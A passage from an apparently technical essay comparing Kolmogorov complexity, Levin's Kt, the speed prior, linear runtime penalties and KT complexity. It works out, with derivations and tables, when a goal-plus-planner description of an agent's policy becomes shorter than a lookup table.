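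A reply in the same discussion points out that the advice could be a short program for learning, and that a short program can produce a lot of text that looks highly optimised. Its example is an imaginary species that writes 20-gigabyte books containing only the letter "a". Such a book would almost never arise by chance, but a few bits are enough to specify it.

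## How do the speed prior and linear penalties charge for the same search?

Kt assigns each object a number of bits, while a prior assigns it a probability. If a prior gives a program the weight w, that converts to log₂(1/w) bits, so a weight of 1/1,024 corresponds to 10 bits. Ray Solomonoff's prior, the best-known one of this kind, gives each program p the weight 2^(−|p|), which converts to the program's length in bits, however long it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior also penalises running time, though less than one might expect from its name.

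### From phases to probabilities

Schmidhuber built his prior on the phases of FAST, the version of Levin search that prints everything. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so he gives it half the probability:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−i) × S_i(x), summed over all phases i,

where S_i(x) is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x in phase i. A program counts as printing x if its output begins with x, because Schmidhuber was interested in strings that might go on forever.

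The string Schmidhuber had in mind was the history of the universe. He assumed that some machine with limited resources computes it, so histories that take longer to compute should be less likely. He postulated that the strings that the most efficient method of computing everything can't produce within time t should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. FAST is that method, up to a constant factor, and it needs about 2^k steps to complete k phases. Strings that it hasn't printed by then can only get probability from later phases, which have a total probability of 2^(−k). Schmidhuber concludes that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times longer than it has lasted so far.

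He also describes the prior as a coin-tossing algorithm called GUESS, which produces a string beginning with x with probability S(x):

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a time limit of 2^i steps.
2. Run a universal computer one step at a time, and stop when it exceeds the time limit.
3. Whenever the computer requests another bit of its program, toss the coin to determine the bit, and halve the time limit.

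The 20-bit program that takes 2^30 steps needs an initial time limit of at least 2^50, because the limit halves each time the computer reads a bit. GUESS sets a limit that high with probability 2^(−49), since the first 49 tosses must all be tails. The coin must then produce the right 20 bits, which has probability 2^(−20), so GUESS completes the program with probability 2^(−69). The 45-bit program that takes 32 steps needs the same initial limit, but the coin must get 45 bits right, so the probability is only 2^(−94). The two programs tie under Kt, but GUESS completes the short, slow one about 34 million times as often.

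Adding a bit to the program therefore reduces the probability twice, once because the coin has to produce that bit and once because the time limit halves. Doubling the running time reduces it only once.

*The New AI* (2003) gives a version of GUESS that starts with a limit of one step and tosses a coin only when it reaches the limit. Heads doubles the limit and tails ends the run. A program still needs |p| + log₂ t doublings, so the probabilities are the same as in the original GUESS up to a constant factor.

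### Two bits of cost for each bit of program

Filan and colleagues prove the general result as Proposition 3 of their paper. Suppose a program first finishes in phase i. It contributes 2^(−i) × 2^(−|p|) in that phase, half as much in the next, and so on, which adds up to twice the first contribution. We know that i is |p| + log₂ t rounded up, so 2^(−i) is within a factor of two of 2^(−|p|)/t. Up to a constant factor, therefore,

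S(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over all programs that print x. The cost of a single program is

2|p| + log₂ t.

Relative to a bit of program length, the speed prior penalises a doubling of running time half as much as Kt does. A trick that speeds up a planner but takes 10 bits to write down therefore has to make it more than a million times faster to reduce the total penalty, compared with 1,024 times under Kt.

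We can now put the exhaustive search for a policy into this formula. (The costs of searches and listings in what follows are again short derivations from the definitions, not published results.) The goal-plus-planner description costs

2G + T log₂(ao) + log₂ c.

With two actions, two observations, T = 20, G = 1,000 and c = 1,000, this is 2,050 bits. The lookup table takes about 2,097,170 bits, so the goal still takes far fewer.

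The change matters more for a single action sequence, where listing and exhaustive search tied under Kt. Under the speed prior, each further choice between two moves adds two bits to the penalty for listing but only one to the penalty for search. If the sequence is long enough, the goal and planner have a lower penalty than the listing, even when the planner tries every sequence.

### The other speed prior

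Filan and colleagues also proposed a prior that follows Kt directly. Their Kt-based prior gives each program the weight

2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

so its cost is |p| + log₂ t. In terms of phases, each program that finishes in a phase counts once, whatever its length, whereas in Schmidhuber's prior it counts 2^(−|p|) times.

Online discussions often call the Kt-based weighting "the speed prior". *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* does so, and its argument that a brute-force agent can't be more probable than the stored solution depends on using that weighting instead of Schmidhuber's prior. Under Schmidhuber's prior, storing an n-bit solution adds about 2n bits to the penalty, but searching for it adds only n, so a searching agent whose program is shorter than about n/2 bits would be more probable than the stored solution.

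Schmidhuber's postulate doesn't settle which prior is right, because it exists in two versions. The version in *The New AI* requires only that the strings no method can compute within time t have a total probability at most inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues prove that the Kt-based prior satisfies this. A program p that needs more than t steps has a weight below 2^(−|p|)/t, and by the Kraft inequality these weights add up to at most 1/t.

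The original version uses the time FAST takes, which is much longer because FAST also runs all the other programs. Most strings of n bits have no program much shorter than themselves, so FAST needs roughly 2^n steps to produce them. The original postulate therefore allows them a total probability of about 2^(−n). Since there are about 2^n such strings, each gets about 2^(−2n) on average, a penalty of two bits for each bit of string. The Kt-based prior gives each at least 2^(−n) divided by a polynomial in n, far more than the postulate allows. So the original postulate leads to the speed prior and rules out the Kt-based one, while the later version allows both.

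Both priors favour fast programs in the long run. Suppose one program prints the first n symbols of an endless sequence within f(n) steps. Schmidhuber shows for his prior, and Filan and colleagues for theirs, that programs slower than this by an ever-growing factor contribute a share of the total probability that shrinks to zero. The cart's alternating column of moves is the beginning of such a sequence. The rule "always move against the latest gust" prints n moves in time proportional to n, whereas exhaustive search takes time proportional to n². As the horizon grows, almost all the probability therefore goes to programs faster than the exhaustive planner, no matter how much longer the rule's program is than the planner.

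### What a cheap description is worth to a predictor

A cheap description has a practical meaning if we use the prior to predict. A predictor sees a sequence one bit at a time, guesses the next bit and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for each wrong guess. Filan and colleagues compare a predictor that uses the Kt-based prior with one that knows the true distribution μ of the data. They assume that a polynomial-time program can compute μ to within a constant factor. Then

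L_Kt − L_μ ≤ 2D_n + 2√(L_μ × D_n), with D_n = O(log n),

where L_Kt and L_μ are the expected total losses of the two predictors over n steps. D_n measures how much less probability the prior gives to the data than μ does, and it grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Since L_μ can't exceed n, the extra loss grows at most like √(n log n). If the sequence is deterministic, the informed predictor makes no mistakes, and the other predictor makes a number that grows at most logarithmically.

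Filan and colleagues prove only the deterministic result for Schmidhuber's prior. Their proof doesn't extend to random data because a program that reproduces such data must contain the outcomes of the random events. This takes about log₂(1/μ(x)) bits, and the speed prior counts each bit twice. The proof therefore guarantees the data a probability of only about μ(x)², not μ(x). For a fair coin, the resulting bound grows in proportion to the number of tosses, so it is useless. They suspect that the stochastic result is false for the speed prior but leave the question open.

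Schmidhuber's conference paper *The Speed Prior* (2002) promises "near-optimal computable predictions" in its title. *The New AI* states the condition for this, which is that the data come from a distribution that S dominates, meaning that S gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the distribution gives it. S doesn't dominate every distribution that a computer can evaluate quickly.

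An agent's policy is deterministic, so under both priors the number of mistakes made in predicting it is at most 2 ln(1/S(x)), or about 1.4 for each bit of cost. A reader who has a description of the environment could go through the agent's lookup table from the top, using the prior to guess each entry before looking at it. At T = 20 the table has 1,048,575 entries. If the goal-plus-planner description costs 1,050 bits under the Kt-based prior, the reader will guess wrong at most about 1,460 times. Under the speed prior the same program costs 2,050 bits, and the limit is about 2,840. If the table itself is the lowest-cost description, the limit is higher than the number of entries, so it guarantees nothing. These limits apply only to mistakes, and the reader might need an enormous amount of time to compute the prior.

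### A fixed price per step

A linear runtime penalty charges

|p| + λt,

where λ is the price of one step in bits. This is how someone who rents a computer by the hour pays for it, since the hundredth hour costs as much as the first. Under Kt, by contrast, a hundred hours cost only 6.6 bits more than one hour.

Suppose λ is one billionth, so that a machine performing a billion steps per second adds one bit to the penalty each second. The exhaustive search at T = 20 takes 1.1 × 10^15 steps, so it adds 1.1 million bits instead of the 50 added by a logarithmic penalty. This makes the total for the goal-plus-planner description slightly higher than the total for the lookup table, which takes a thousandth of a second to copy. If λ were a thousand times smaller, the search would add only 1,100 bits, and the goal-plus-planner total would be much lower than the table's. Adding one more decision doubles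 the size of the table but quadruples the linear penalty for the search.

So the result depends on λ, whose value the theory doesn't fix, and on what counts as a step. Suppose we move to a machine that needs ten steps for each step of the old one. Kt adds 3.3 bits to every program's total, so the ranking doesn't change. Under a linear penalty, every program's time penalty becomes ten times as large, and a different program may have the lowest total.

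We could also turn the linear penalty into a prior by giving each program the weight 2^(−|p|−λt). Programs that need more than t steps would then have a total weight below 2^(−λt). If λ is one billionth and t is 10^12 steps, that bound is 2^(−1,000), while Schmidhuber's postulate would give a total of about 10^(−12). The linear penalty also limits useful running time much more tightly than Kt does. If λ is small, a program that simply copies out a string of |x| bits has a total |p| + λt only slightly above |x|, so no program that runs for much longer than |x|/λ steps can have the smallest total. Under Kt, the corresponding limit grows exponentially with |x|.

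If λ is large, the time needed just to print x adds a lot to the cost, as it did for the row of a million zeros. At λ = 1, the program that copies x out costs about 2|x|, and no shorter description can save more than about half of that.

### KT complexity

We can avoid this problem by timing how long a program takes to answer one question about the string instead of printing all of it. KT complexity, which Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2006), in *Power from Random Strings*, studied alongside Kt, works this way. (The capital T distinguishes it from Levin's Kt.) As *Minimum Circuit Size, Graph Isomorphism, and Related Problems* (2017) sets out the definition, a universal machine receives a position i and a symbol, and has to decide whether that symbol stands at position i of x. It must also recognise where the string ends. KT(x) is the smallest possible value of

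|d| + t,

where d is a description of x and t is the number of steps within which the machine can answer every such question. The machine has random access to d, which means that it can jump to any bit without reading the ones before it.

*A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) gives the reason for measuring time this way. Generating the whole string is wasteful if we only want one bit, and a program that produces each bit from its index may be much faster.

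A lookup table does well under KT because the machine jumps to the right entry, so the time for one answer grows only with the length of the index, which is about 20 bits at T = 20. The exhaustive planner does very badly because it needs 10^15 steps to work out the first move. Each step adds as much to KT as a bit does, so the planner's KT is higher than the table's at every horizon.

But a goal can still have a smaller penalty than the table if the planner is fast. For the cart at T = 20, dynamic programming considers 3,160 combinations, which take 158,000 steps at 50 steps each. With a program of 1,000 bits, the total is 159,000, about 15% of the table's penalty.

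KT is also closely related to the size of circuits, the networks of logic gates that Liberatore used to represent policies. Consider a table with 2^m entries of one bit each. Let κ be its KT complexity and s the size of the smallest circuit that computes any entry from its m-bit index. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) quotes the bounds that Allender and co-authors proved,

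s ≤ Cκ²(κ² + m) and κ ≤ Cs²(log s + log m),

for some constant C, with adjustments for a few small sizes. Circuit size here includes the input gates as well as the connections.

These bounds are loose, and *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* suggests that the two measures may not capture the same idea. But the bounds are tight enough to extend Liberatore's result to KT. When every optimal policy needs circuits whose size grows faster than any polynomial, the KT complexity of every optimal policy does too.

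### When speed counts for too much

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, an online post about selecting machine-learning models by their speed, uses "the speed prior" for a class of measures. Some combine program length with worst-case or average running time. Others combine circuit size with depth, the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The author remarks that with a strong enough bias towards speed, we "just get a lookup table that memorizes everything".

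Such a table has no entries for situations outside the data. The post gives the example of spheres bouncing around in a box. If the spheres in the data collide only with close neighbours, the fastest program checks only for those collisions, and it fails once the spheres mix. A short program would apply the same rule to every pair. In defence of favouring speed, the author replies that sufficiently varied data, together with a reasonable weight on simplicity, might prevent this failure.

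A commenter on the post points out that the remark about lookup tables isn't true for circuit depth. A circuit that selects one of n table entries needs a depth of about log n, because it has to use every bit of the index. If the right answer is the last bit of the input, a circuit of constant depth is enough, so even a pure preference for shallow circuits would reject the table. The author replies that realistic tasks need more depth than a table does, and calls this a mild assumption. That assumption is false for the cart, whose best move depends only on the latest gust, because a circuit that reads that one observation is shallower than a table with a million histories.

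The post also objects that someone has to choose how to balance speed against simplicity. Running time on a Turing machine can't define a probability distribution by itself, so a prior has to include something like program length, and the two need relative weights. Circuit size avoids this choice because the number of gates is already a kind of description length, but there is no particular reason to think it balances speed and simplicity correctly.

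### The measures side by side

For measures with a logarithmic charge, the choice comes down to two numbers in the general form

α|p| + β log₂ t.

Kolmogorov complexity has α = 1 and β = 0, Kt has α = β = 1, and the speed prior has α = 2 and β = 1. To define a prior, α must be at least 1, since otherwise the weights of all programs add up to infinity, but β can be any non-negative number. Only the ratio β/α affects how programs rank against each other. It is 0 for Kolmogorov complexity, 1/2 for the speed prior and 1 for Kt.

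For a single action sequence, each further move adds α log₂ a bits to the penalty for the listing and β log₂ a bits to the penalty for an exhaustive search. If β is smaller than α, the goal explanation eventually has the lower penalty, and if β is larger, the listing's advantage grows with every move. In Kt, α and β are equal, so further moves don't change the difference between the two penalties.

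The table gives the charges for an exhaustive search that produces a whole policy. The last column uses two actions, two observations, T = 20, G = 1,000, c = 1,000 and λ = 10⁻⁹.

| Measure | One extra program bit | Doubling the time from t to 2t | Goal and exhaustive search | At T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | 1 | 0 | G | 1,000 |
| Speed prior | 2 | 1 | 2G + T log₂(ao) + log₂ c | 2,050 |
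| Kt and the Kt-based prior | 1 | 1 | G + T log₂(ao) + log₂ c | 1,050 |
| General logarithmic form | α | β | αG + β(T log₂(ao) + log₂ c) | 1,000α + 50β |
| Linear penalty | 1 | λt | G + λc(ao)^T | 1.1 million |
| KT (time for one answer) | 1 | t | G + c(ao)^T | 1.1 × 10^15 |

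## At what horizon does a goal become cheaper than a lookup table?

We compare the measures on one example. An agent has two actions and two observations at each step (a = o = 2), and its goal and planner together take G = 1,500 bits. For each measure, we find the crossover horizon, the smallest T at which the goal-plus-planner description takes fewer bits than the listing. We calculated the figures directly from the definitions rather than taking them from published results.

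We assume that copying a listing takes one step per entry. We also assume that exactly one move is best after each history, so the planner reproduces the table without extra instructions. We give the planner the description of the environment and don't count it toward the planner's complexity. Goldberg and colleagues define a conditional form of Levin complexity that fits this case, Kt(x | y), in which the program receives y as input. They round the logarithm of the running time up to a whole number, which doesn't change any of the crossovers.

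### A whole policy under logarithmic charges

Suppose the exhaustive planner takes 2^10 steps to evaluate each outcome. There are about 4^T outcomes, so the planner runs for 2^(2T+10) steps, which adds 2T + 10 bits under both Kt and the speed prior. The lookup table has 2^T − 1 entries of one bit each, and copying it adds about T bits.

| Horizon T | K: table | K: goal | Kt: table | Kt: goal | Speed prior: table | Speed prior: goal |
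|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 511 | 1,500 | 520 | 1,528 | 1,031 | 3,028 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,500 | 1,033 | 1,530 | 2,056 | 3,030 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 1,500 | 2,058 | 1,532 | 4,105 | 3,032 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1,500 | 4,107 | 1,534 | 8,202 | 3,034 |

All three measures have the same crossover horizon, T = 11. The table doubles in length with each decision, while the cost of the goal barely changes, so the crossover comes when the table outgrows G. In general the table takes about o^T × log₂ a/(o − 1) bits. Setting this equal to G gives

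T ≈ log_o((o − 1)G / log₂ a),

which for two actions and two observations is log₂ 1,500, or about 10.55. The agent can't make a fraction of a decision, so the goal becomes cheaper at T = 11.

The logarithmic time term in Kt hardly affects this result. At T = 11 it adds 32 bits to the goal and 11 to the table. The 21-bit difference is equivalent to raising G from 1,500 to 1,521, which would move the crossover by about a fiftieth of a decision. Even if each evaluation took 2^500 steps instead of 2^10, the goal would still have the lower Kt at T = 11, with 2,022 bits compared with 2,058 for the table.

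In the general form α|p| + β log₂ t, the goal has a lower total than the table at T = 11 if 547α is greater than 21β, since the table is 547 bits longer than G. To delay the crossover, a measure would therefore have to weight a doubling of running time more than 26 times as heavily as a bit of program, whereas Kt weights them equally.

*Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021) makes a similar argument without numbers, using the number of tasks instead of the horizon. A lookup table's length grows in proportion to the number of tasks it covers. Carauleanu expects the description of a program that learns each task to grow only logarithmically, and both to take about the same time to produce an answer in the long run. The speed prior might therefore favour the table when there are few tasks and the learning program when there are many.

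The same exponential growth arose in an older debate about "universal plans", tables that give a robot an action for every possible situation. Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such tables are impractical. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors can face 2^n situations, and he showed by counting that a typical plan needs a circuit with on the order of 2^n gates. An agent that remembers ten gusts of wind can face 2^10 situations, as many as a robot with ten sensors.

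Ginsberg's example is stacking nine blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 possible arrangements. Even at one bit per arrangement, a lookup table would be about 240 times as long as a 1,500-bit program.

Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that storing reactions reduces the average time needed to choose a response, which can justify the extra space. He considered both extremes undesirable. How much space is worth using depends on how heavily time is weighted, and when time is counted logarithmically, each extra step adds very little to the total for a long computation.

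### The window under a linear penalty

Let λ, the number of bits added per step, be 2^(−30), which is about one bit per second on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The search then adds 2^(2T+10) × 2^(−30) = 2^(2T−20) bits. For T up to 20, copying the table adds at most about a thousandth of a bit.

| Horizon T | Table (bits) | Goal and exhaustive search (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,501 |
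| 11 | 2,047 | 1,504 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2,524 |
| 19 | 524,287 | 263,644 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,050,076 |

The goal takes fewer bits than the lookup table only at horizons from T = 11 to T = 19. At T = 20 it takes 1,501 bits more, and the gap grows quickly after that.

To derive both ends of this window, let x = 2^T be the approximate length of the table and c the number of steps per evaluation. The goal is cheaper if G + λcx² < x, or

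λcx² − x + G < 0.

This holds when x lies between the two roots of the quadratic,

x = (1 ± √(1 − 4λcG)) / (2λc).

For a small λ, the roots are close to G and 1/(λc). In the example they are about 1,502 and 1,047,074. Their base-2 logarithms are 10.55 and just under 20, so the window covers horizons of 11 to 19 decisions. The lower end is the same crossover as before. The upper end depends on how heavily time is weighted, and halving λ extends the window by one decision.

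If 4λcG is greater than 1, there are no real roots, and the goal has a higher total complexity than the table at every horizon. This happens when λ is above about 1/6,144,000, or 2^(−22.55). The exact limit is slightly lower because T has to be a whole number. It occurs at T = 12, where the table is 2,595 bits longer than G and the search takes 2^34 steps. This puts the limit at 2,595/2^34, or about 2^(−22.7), which is one bit per 6.6 million steps. The machine would perform those 6.6 million steps in about seven milliseconds. *Musings on the Speed Prior* warns that a strong enough bias towards speed leads to a lookup table, and here quite a modest bias is enough.

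### Part table, part planner

The window has an upper end only if the planner has to compute every result. A commenter on Carauleanu's post discusses chess endgame databases, which take up petabytes although programs of a few kilobytes can compute them. The commenter suggests that a measure counting both space and time would favour storing the most frequent endgames and computing the rest when needed.

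At T = 20, the table and the goal each take about a million bits under the linear penalty. Suppose the program instead stores the moves for the first ten decisions and searches for the last ten. The stored part has 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 entries. The searches are much shorter because they start halfway through the episode. Together they take about 2^40 steps, which adds about 1,023 bits. Including G, the total is about 3,550 bits, plus a little for the instructions that join the two parts.

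The exhaustive planner spends most of its time on the earliest moves, which need the longest searches but fill the fewest table entries, so storing those moves saves a lot of time and takes very little space. At T = 30, a program that stores the first twenty decisions and searches for the last ten costs about 2.1 million bits, compared with 1.07 billion for the full table. The mixture therefore still costs less than the table at every longer horizon, although the stored moves make up half of its cost at T = 30.

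The mixture also remains worthwhile when time is weighted much more heavily. At the last decision, the planner evaluates only two outcomes, which takes 2^11 steps, to find a move that would take one bit to store. The search is therefore worthwhile if λ is below 2^(−11), provided the horizon is long enough to make up for G. Under Kt the mixture has no advantage, because the whole search at T = 20 adds only 50 bits.

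### A single action sequence

For a single sequence, we assume the planner takes T steps to evaluate each of the 2^T possibilities. As before, exhaustive search then has the same Kt as listing the sequence, plus the 1,500 bits of G, so using the goal never gives a lower Kt.

Under the speed prior, the listing's total is 2T + log₂ T bits and the goal's is 2G + T + log₂ T bits. The totals are equal at T = 2G = 3,000, and the goal's is lower from T = 3,001 onward. With 4,000 moves, the goal's total is about 7,012 bits and the listing's is about 8,012. The planner's search would take more than 2^4,000 steps.

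The general rule follows from the form α|p| + β log₂ t. The goal is cheaper if

αG + β(T log₂ a + log₂ T) < αT log₂ a + β log₂ T.

The log₂ T terms cancel, which leaves αG < (α − β)T log₂ a. If β is equal to α or greater, this is impossible. If α is greater than β, the goal becomes cheaper once

T log₂ a > αG/(α − β).

Kolmogorov complexity has β = 0, so the threshold is G and the crossover is at T = 1,501. The threshold for the speed prior is 2G. A measure with β = 0.9α would have a threshold of 10G, or 15,000 moves, and the threshold goes to infinity as β approaches α. If an evaluation took 50 steps per move instead of one, the crossover under the speed prior would shift by about six moves.

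A linear penalty on running time is far less favourable to the search. The goal can't have a lower total than the lookup table until T exceeds 1,500, and by then the planner has more than 2^1,500 sequences to try. For the goal to have the lower total, the penalty per step would have to be below about 2^(−1,512).

The rule also applies to a planner that searches through complete lookup tables for a policy, with the length of the table replacing T log₂ a. With such a planner, the goal's total never falls below the table's under Kt, but it does under the speed prior once the table is longer than about 3,009 bits, just over 2G. This happens at T = 12, where the total is about 7,116 bits for the goal and 8,202 for the table. Even this extremely wasteful planner delays the crossover by just one decision under the speed prior.

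### When planning is free

Some comparisons don't count the planner's running time. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent rather than a device. They describe an agent by what it optimises and a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. They consider using the speed prior to penalise devices for running time, without counting the time the agent takes to plan, and warn that "everything may look like an agent".

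A contrived reward can produce whatever the device does. Such a reward takes about as many bits as the device's program, but the speed prior counts each bit of the program twice. To correct this, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting each bit of the reward twice as well.

To test this remedy on the single action sequence, we treat all 1,500 bits as the description of the goal. If planning time is not counted, the goal totals 1,500 bits, and the listing exceeds that from T = 746. Doubling the goal's total moves the crossover to T = 1,495. This is almost the same as under Kolmogorov complexity, but only half the horizon that the speed prior gives when it includes the search time. The remedy corrects the double counting of bits but still omits the search time.

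### A planner that uses a map

Suppose an agent on an open 64 by 64 grid can move in four directions, always sees which cell it is in, and has the goal of reaching a target cell by a shortest route. It doesn't need to remember its history, so its lookup table has one entry per cell. With *a* actions and *S* cells there are a^S possible policies, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes for agents that can see the full state. Here that is 4^4,096, so the table takes 8,192 bits.

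The planner can use value iteration, a form of dynamic programming that updates the value of every state in repeated sweeps. *Value Iteration* (Van Roy, 2025) applies this method to a shortest-path problem on a network of seven points. The values of points near the destination settle first, and no value changes after the fourth sweep.

The longest route on our grid is 126 moves, from one corner to the opposite one, so 128 sweeps are more than enough. Each sweep considers 4,096 cells and four moves. If each combination takes one step, the total is

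128 × 4,096 × 4 = 2^21 steps.

Under Kt, the goal therefore takes 1,500 + 21 = 1,521 bits, and the table takes 8,192 + 12 = 8,204 bits. Under the speed prior, they take 3,021 and 16,396 bits respectively.

The goal is 6,692 bits shorter than the lookup table but takes 2^21 − 2^12 more steps than copying it. Under a linear penalty of λ bits per step, the goal has the lower total if λ is below about 1/313. This threshold is roughly 21,000 times the value of λ at which the exhaustive planner stopped being competitive.

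The order in which the planner visits the cells can raise this limit further. Van Roy compares two versions of value iteration on a "river swim" problem, in which the large reward lies at the far end of a row of states. The version that updates the states one at a time, using each new value immediately, finishes after one sweep, while the version that updates them all together needs as many sweeps as there are states. On our grid, a planner that starts from a target in the corner and works outwards also needs only one sweep. Kt falls by 7 bits, to 1,514, and the goal now has a lower total than the lookup table as long as each step adds less than about half a bit.

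For this agent, whether the goal takes fewer bits than the lookup table depends on the size of the grid, not on the horizon. An n by n grid needs a table of 2n² bits. At 27 by 27 the table takes 1,458 bits, fewer than the goal. At 28 by 28 it takes 1,568 bits, and the goal takes fewer under Kolmogorov complexity, Kt and the speed prior.

### Shorter rivals than the table

An open grid also allows a good policy with a very short description. The agent can move along its row until it reaches the target's column, and then along the column. If this rule took 200 bits, it would need far fewer bits than either the goal or the table. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (Stefansson and Johansson, 2021) presents algorithms that look for such regularities. One searches for an optimal policy of low complexity, and another maximises performance while limiting the complexity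 at each stage. On a simple navigation task for a mobile robot, the algorithms found policies that matched intuition.

Irregular walls could rule out a simple rule without adding much to the planner's complexity. A shortest route never visits a cell twice, so 4,096 sweeps are enough for any maze on the grid. The goal would then take 1,526 bits under Kt. The linear penalty would be more restrictive, since the goal would need fewer bits than the lookup table only if each step added less than about 1/10,000 bit.

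Structure can also make a stored plan shorter. *Universal Planning* counts circuits for arbitrary functions of the sensors, and *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* argues that this overestimates the size of real plans. A world of N blocks has about N^N states, but its universal plans grow only as N³ because they use variables that stand for whichever block is currently relevant. With ten blocks, there are about ten billion states, but the plan's size is only about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. Such a plan could be shorter than a goal and planner even when a plain table would be far longer.

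But Liberatore's result on circuits suggests that no such shortcut works for every planning problem. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom consider worlds described by true-or-false facts. They show that for any goal there is an exponentially large table in which the agent can quickly look up its next action. There is also a planner of constant size that uses only polynomial memory but may be very slow. They prove that small, fast plans can't exist for all these problems unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The proof works even if no action ever makes a fact false and no action has more than two preconditions.

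Their slow planner gives a more general crossover under Kt. A program that uses a polynomial amount of memory and eventually stops can run for at most exponentially many steps, since otherwise it would repeat an earlier configuration and loop forever. The logarithm of its running time is therefore at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Running the planner for every state adds only one bit per fact to that logarithm. A table with one entry per state is exponentially long, so for large enough problems the goal and planner have lower Kt than the table.

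### How far the results depend on the numbers

The table shows when the goal is cheaper, using G = 1,500 throughout.

| Behaviour and planner | Kolmogorov complexity | Kt | Speed prior | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy, exhaustive search | from T = 11 | from T = 11 | from T = 11 | T = 11 to 19 at λ = 2^(−30); never above about 2^(−22.7) |
| Single sequence, exhaustive search | from T = 1,501 | never | from T = 3,001 | only if λ is below about 2^(−1,512) |
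| 64 by 64 grid, 128 sweeps | yes (1,500 against 8,192) | yes (1,521 against 8,204) | yes (3,021 against 16,396) | if λ is below about 1/313 |

For whole policies, the crossover under a logarithmic penalty depends only weakly on G. A goal and planner of a million bits would have a lower total than the table from T = 20 onwards, and one of a billion bits from T = 30. For single sequences, the crossover grows in proportion to G, but under Kt there is no crossover for any G. The window under the linear penalty is more sensitive to G. At λ = 2^(−30), it shrinks to T = 18 and 19 if G is 150,000 bits, and it disappears if G is above about 262,000 bits.

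The number of actions matters little under Kt. With 1,024 actions instead of two, each table entry takes ten bits and the crossover moves from T = 11 to T = 8. Ginsberg likewise found that the exponential growth of the circuit doesn't depend on the number of actions. Under the linear penalty, however, even a small change in that number can determine whether the goal ever has a lower total than the table. With four actions and λ = 2^(−30), it never does. It comes closest at T = 10, where the goal totals 2,524 bits and the table 2,046.

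With more possible observations, the crossover comes at a shorter horizon. With ten observations instead of two, the goal has a lower Kt than the table from T = 5. If there is only one possible observation, the table becomes a single action sequence, and the crossover under Kt disappears. The growth with the horizon also remains when there are many agents. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) studies teams whose members fall into a few groups of interchangeable agents. Counting how many agents follow each history, instead of tracking them individually, makes the number of joint policies polynomial in the size of the team. But this result is for a fixed horizon, and each agent still has o^T histories.

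The upper end of the linear window also depends on what the table contains. If we index it by the agent's own actions as well as its observations, as *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* does, it has (4^T − 1)/3 entries and grows as fast as the search. If the planner also records its moves in one sweep, then at λ = 2^(−30) the goal and planner become less complex than the table at T = 7 and remain so. A faster planner can also remove the upper end. For the cart, dynamic programming evaluates only about 8T² combinations, while the table still doubles with every decision.

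All these crossovers for whole policies assume that the agent's move depends on its history. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls policies "reactive" if they depend only on the latest observation, and warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. The cart does perfectly well with a reactive policy. Its table needs only three entries at any horizon, an opening move and a response to each of the two gusts, so a 1,500-bit goal and planner never become shorter than the table.

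## What changes if time or behaviour is counted differently?

The crossover horizons depend on four choices. We counted steps on one unspecified machine, added up the time for the whole table, included all the computation, and assumed a complete policy without mistakes. We now change each choice in turn for the same agent, with two actions, two observations, G = 1,500 bits and 2^10 steps per evaluation. Where a figure has no named source, we again derived it from the definitions.

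### A slower or faster machine

A machine that is slower by a constant factor doesn't change how programs rank under Kt, but some machines slow down by more than that. A Turing machine with one tape can imitate a machine with several tapes, but its head has to run back and forth, so t steps can turn into about t². If t steps become t^k, the time term becomes

log₂(t^k) = k log₂ t.

Kt on the new machine then ranks programs the same way as the general form α|p| + β log₂ t with α = 1 and β = k.

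This breaks the tie between listing a single action sequence and searching for it. The goal-plus-planner description now scores G + (k − 1)T bits higher than the listing. With k = 2 and 1,000 moves, the gap grows from 1,500 bits to 2,500. With k = 1/2, the goal-plus-planner description scores lower from 3,001 moves onward, as it does under the speed prior. A quantum computer comes close to k = 1/2, because Grover's algorithm can find one solution among N candidates with about √N evaluations. So the result that a goal and planner never score lower than a listing for a single sequence under Kt only holds on machines that need about 2^T steps to try 2^T sequences.

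For a whole policy, the crossover depends little on k, the weight given to a doubling of running time relative to a bit of program. It stays at T = 11 until k exceeds 26. Even k = 100 delays it by only one decision, to T = 12, where the goal comes to 4,900 bits and the table to 5,295.

The squaring is also a worst case. A one-tape machine loses time in proportion to the stretch of tape its head has to cross, and an exhaustive planner only needs to store its own program and the course of events it is following. If that takes a few thousand cells, moving to one tape would add about a dozen bits and barely change the tie.

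A linear penalty is much more sensitive to how time is counted. At λ = 2^(−30), squaring the search time makes the search at T = 11 add 2^34 bits, about 17 billion, and the window from T = 11 to T = 19 disappears.

Kt uses the same machine to measure length and time, so a new machine changes both. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) measures description length on a fixed reference machine but counts work, his term for computation, in the system under study. His "depth" at margin s is the least work the system needs to produce a result from an input at most s symbols longer than the shortest description. If a different reference machine changes the shortest length by at most c symbols, the original depth lies between the new machine's depths at margins s − c and s + c. The work of any particular run stays the same.

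### Time per decision

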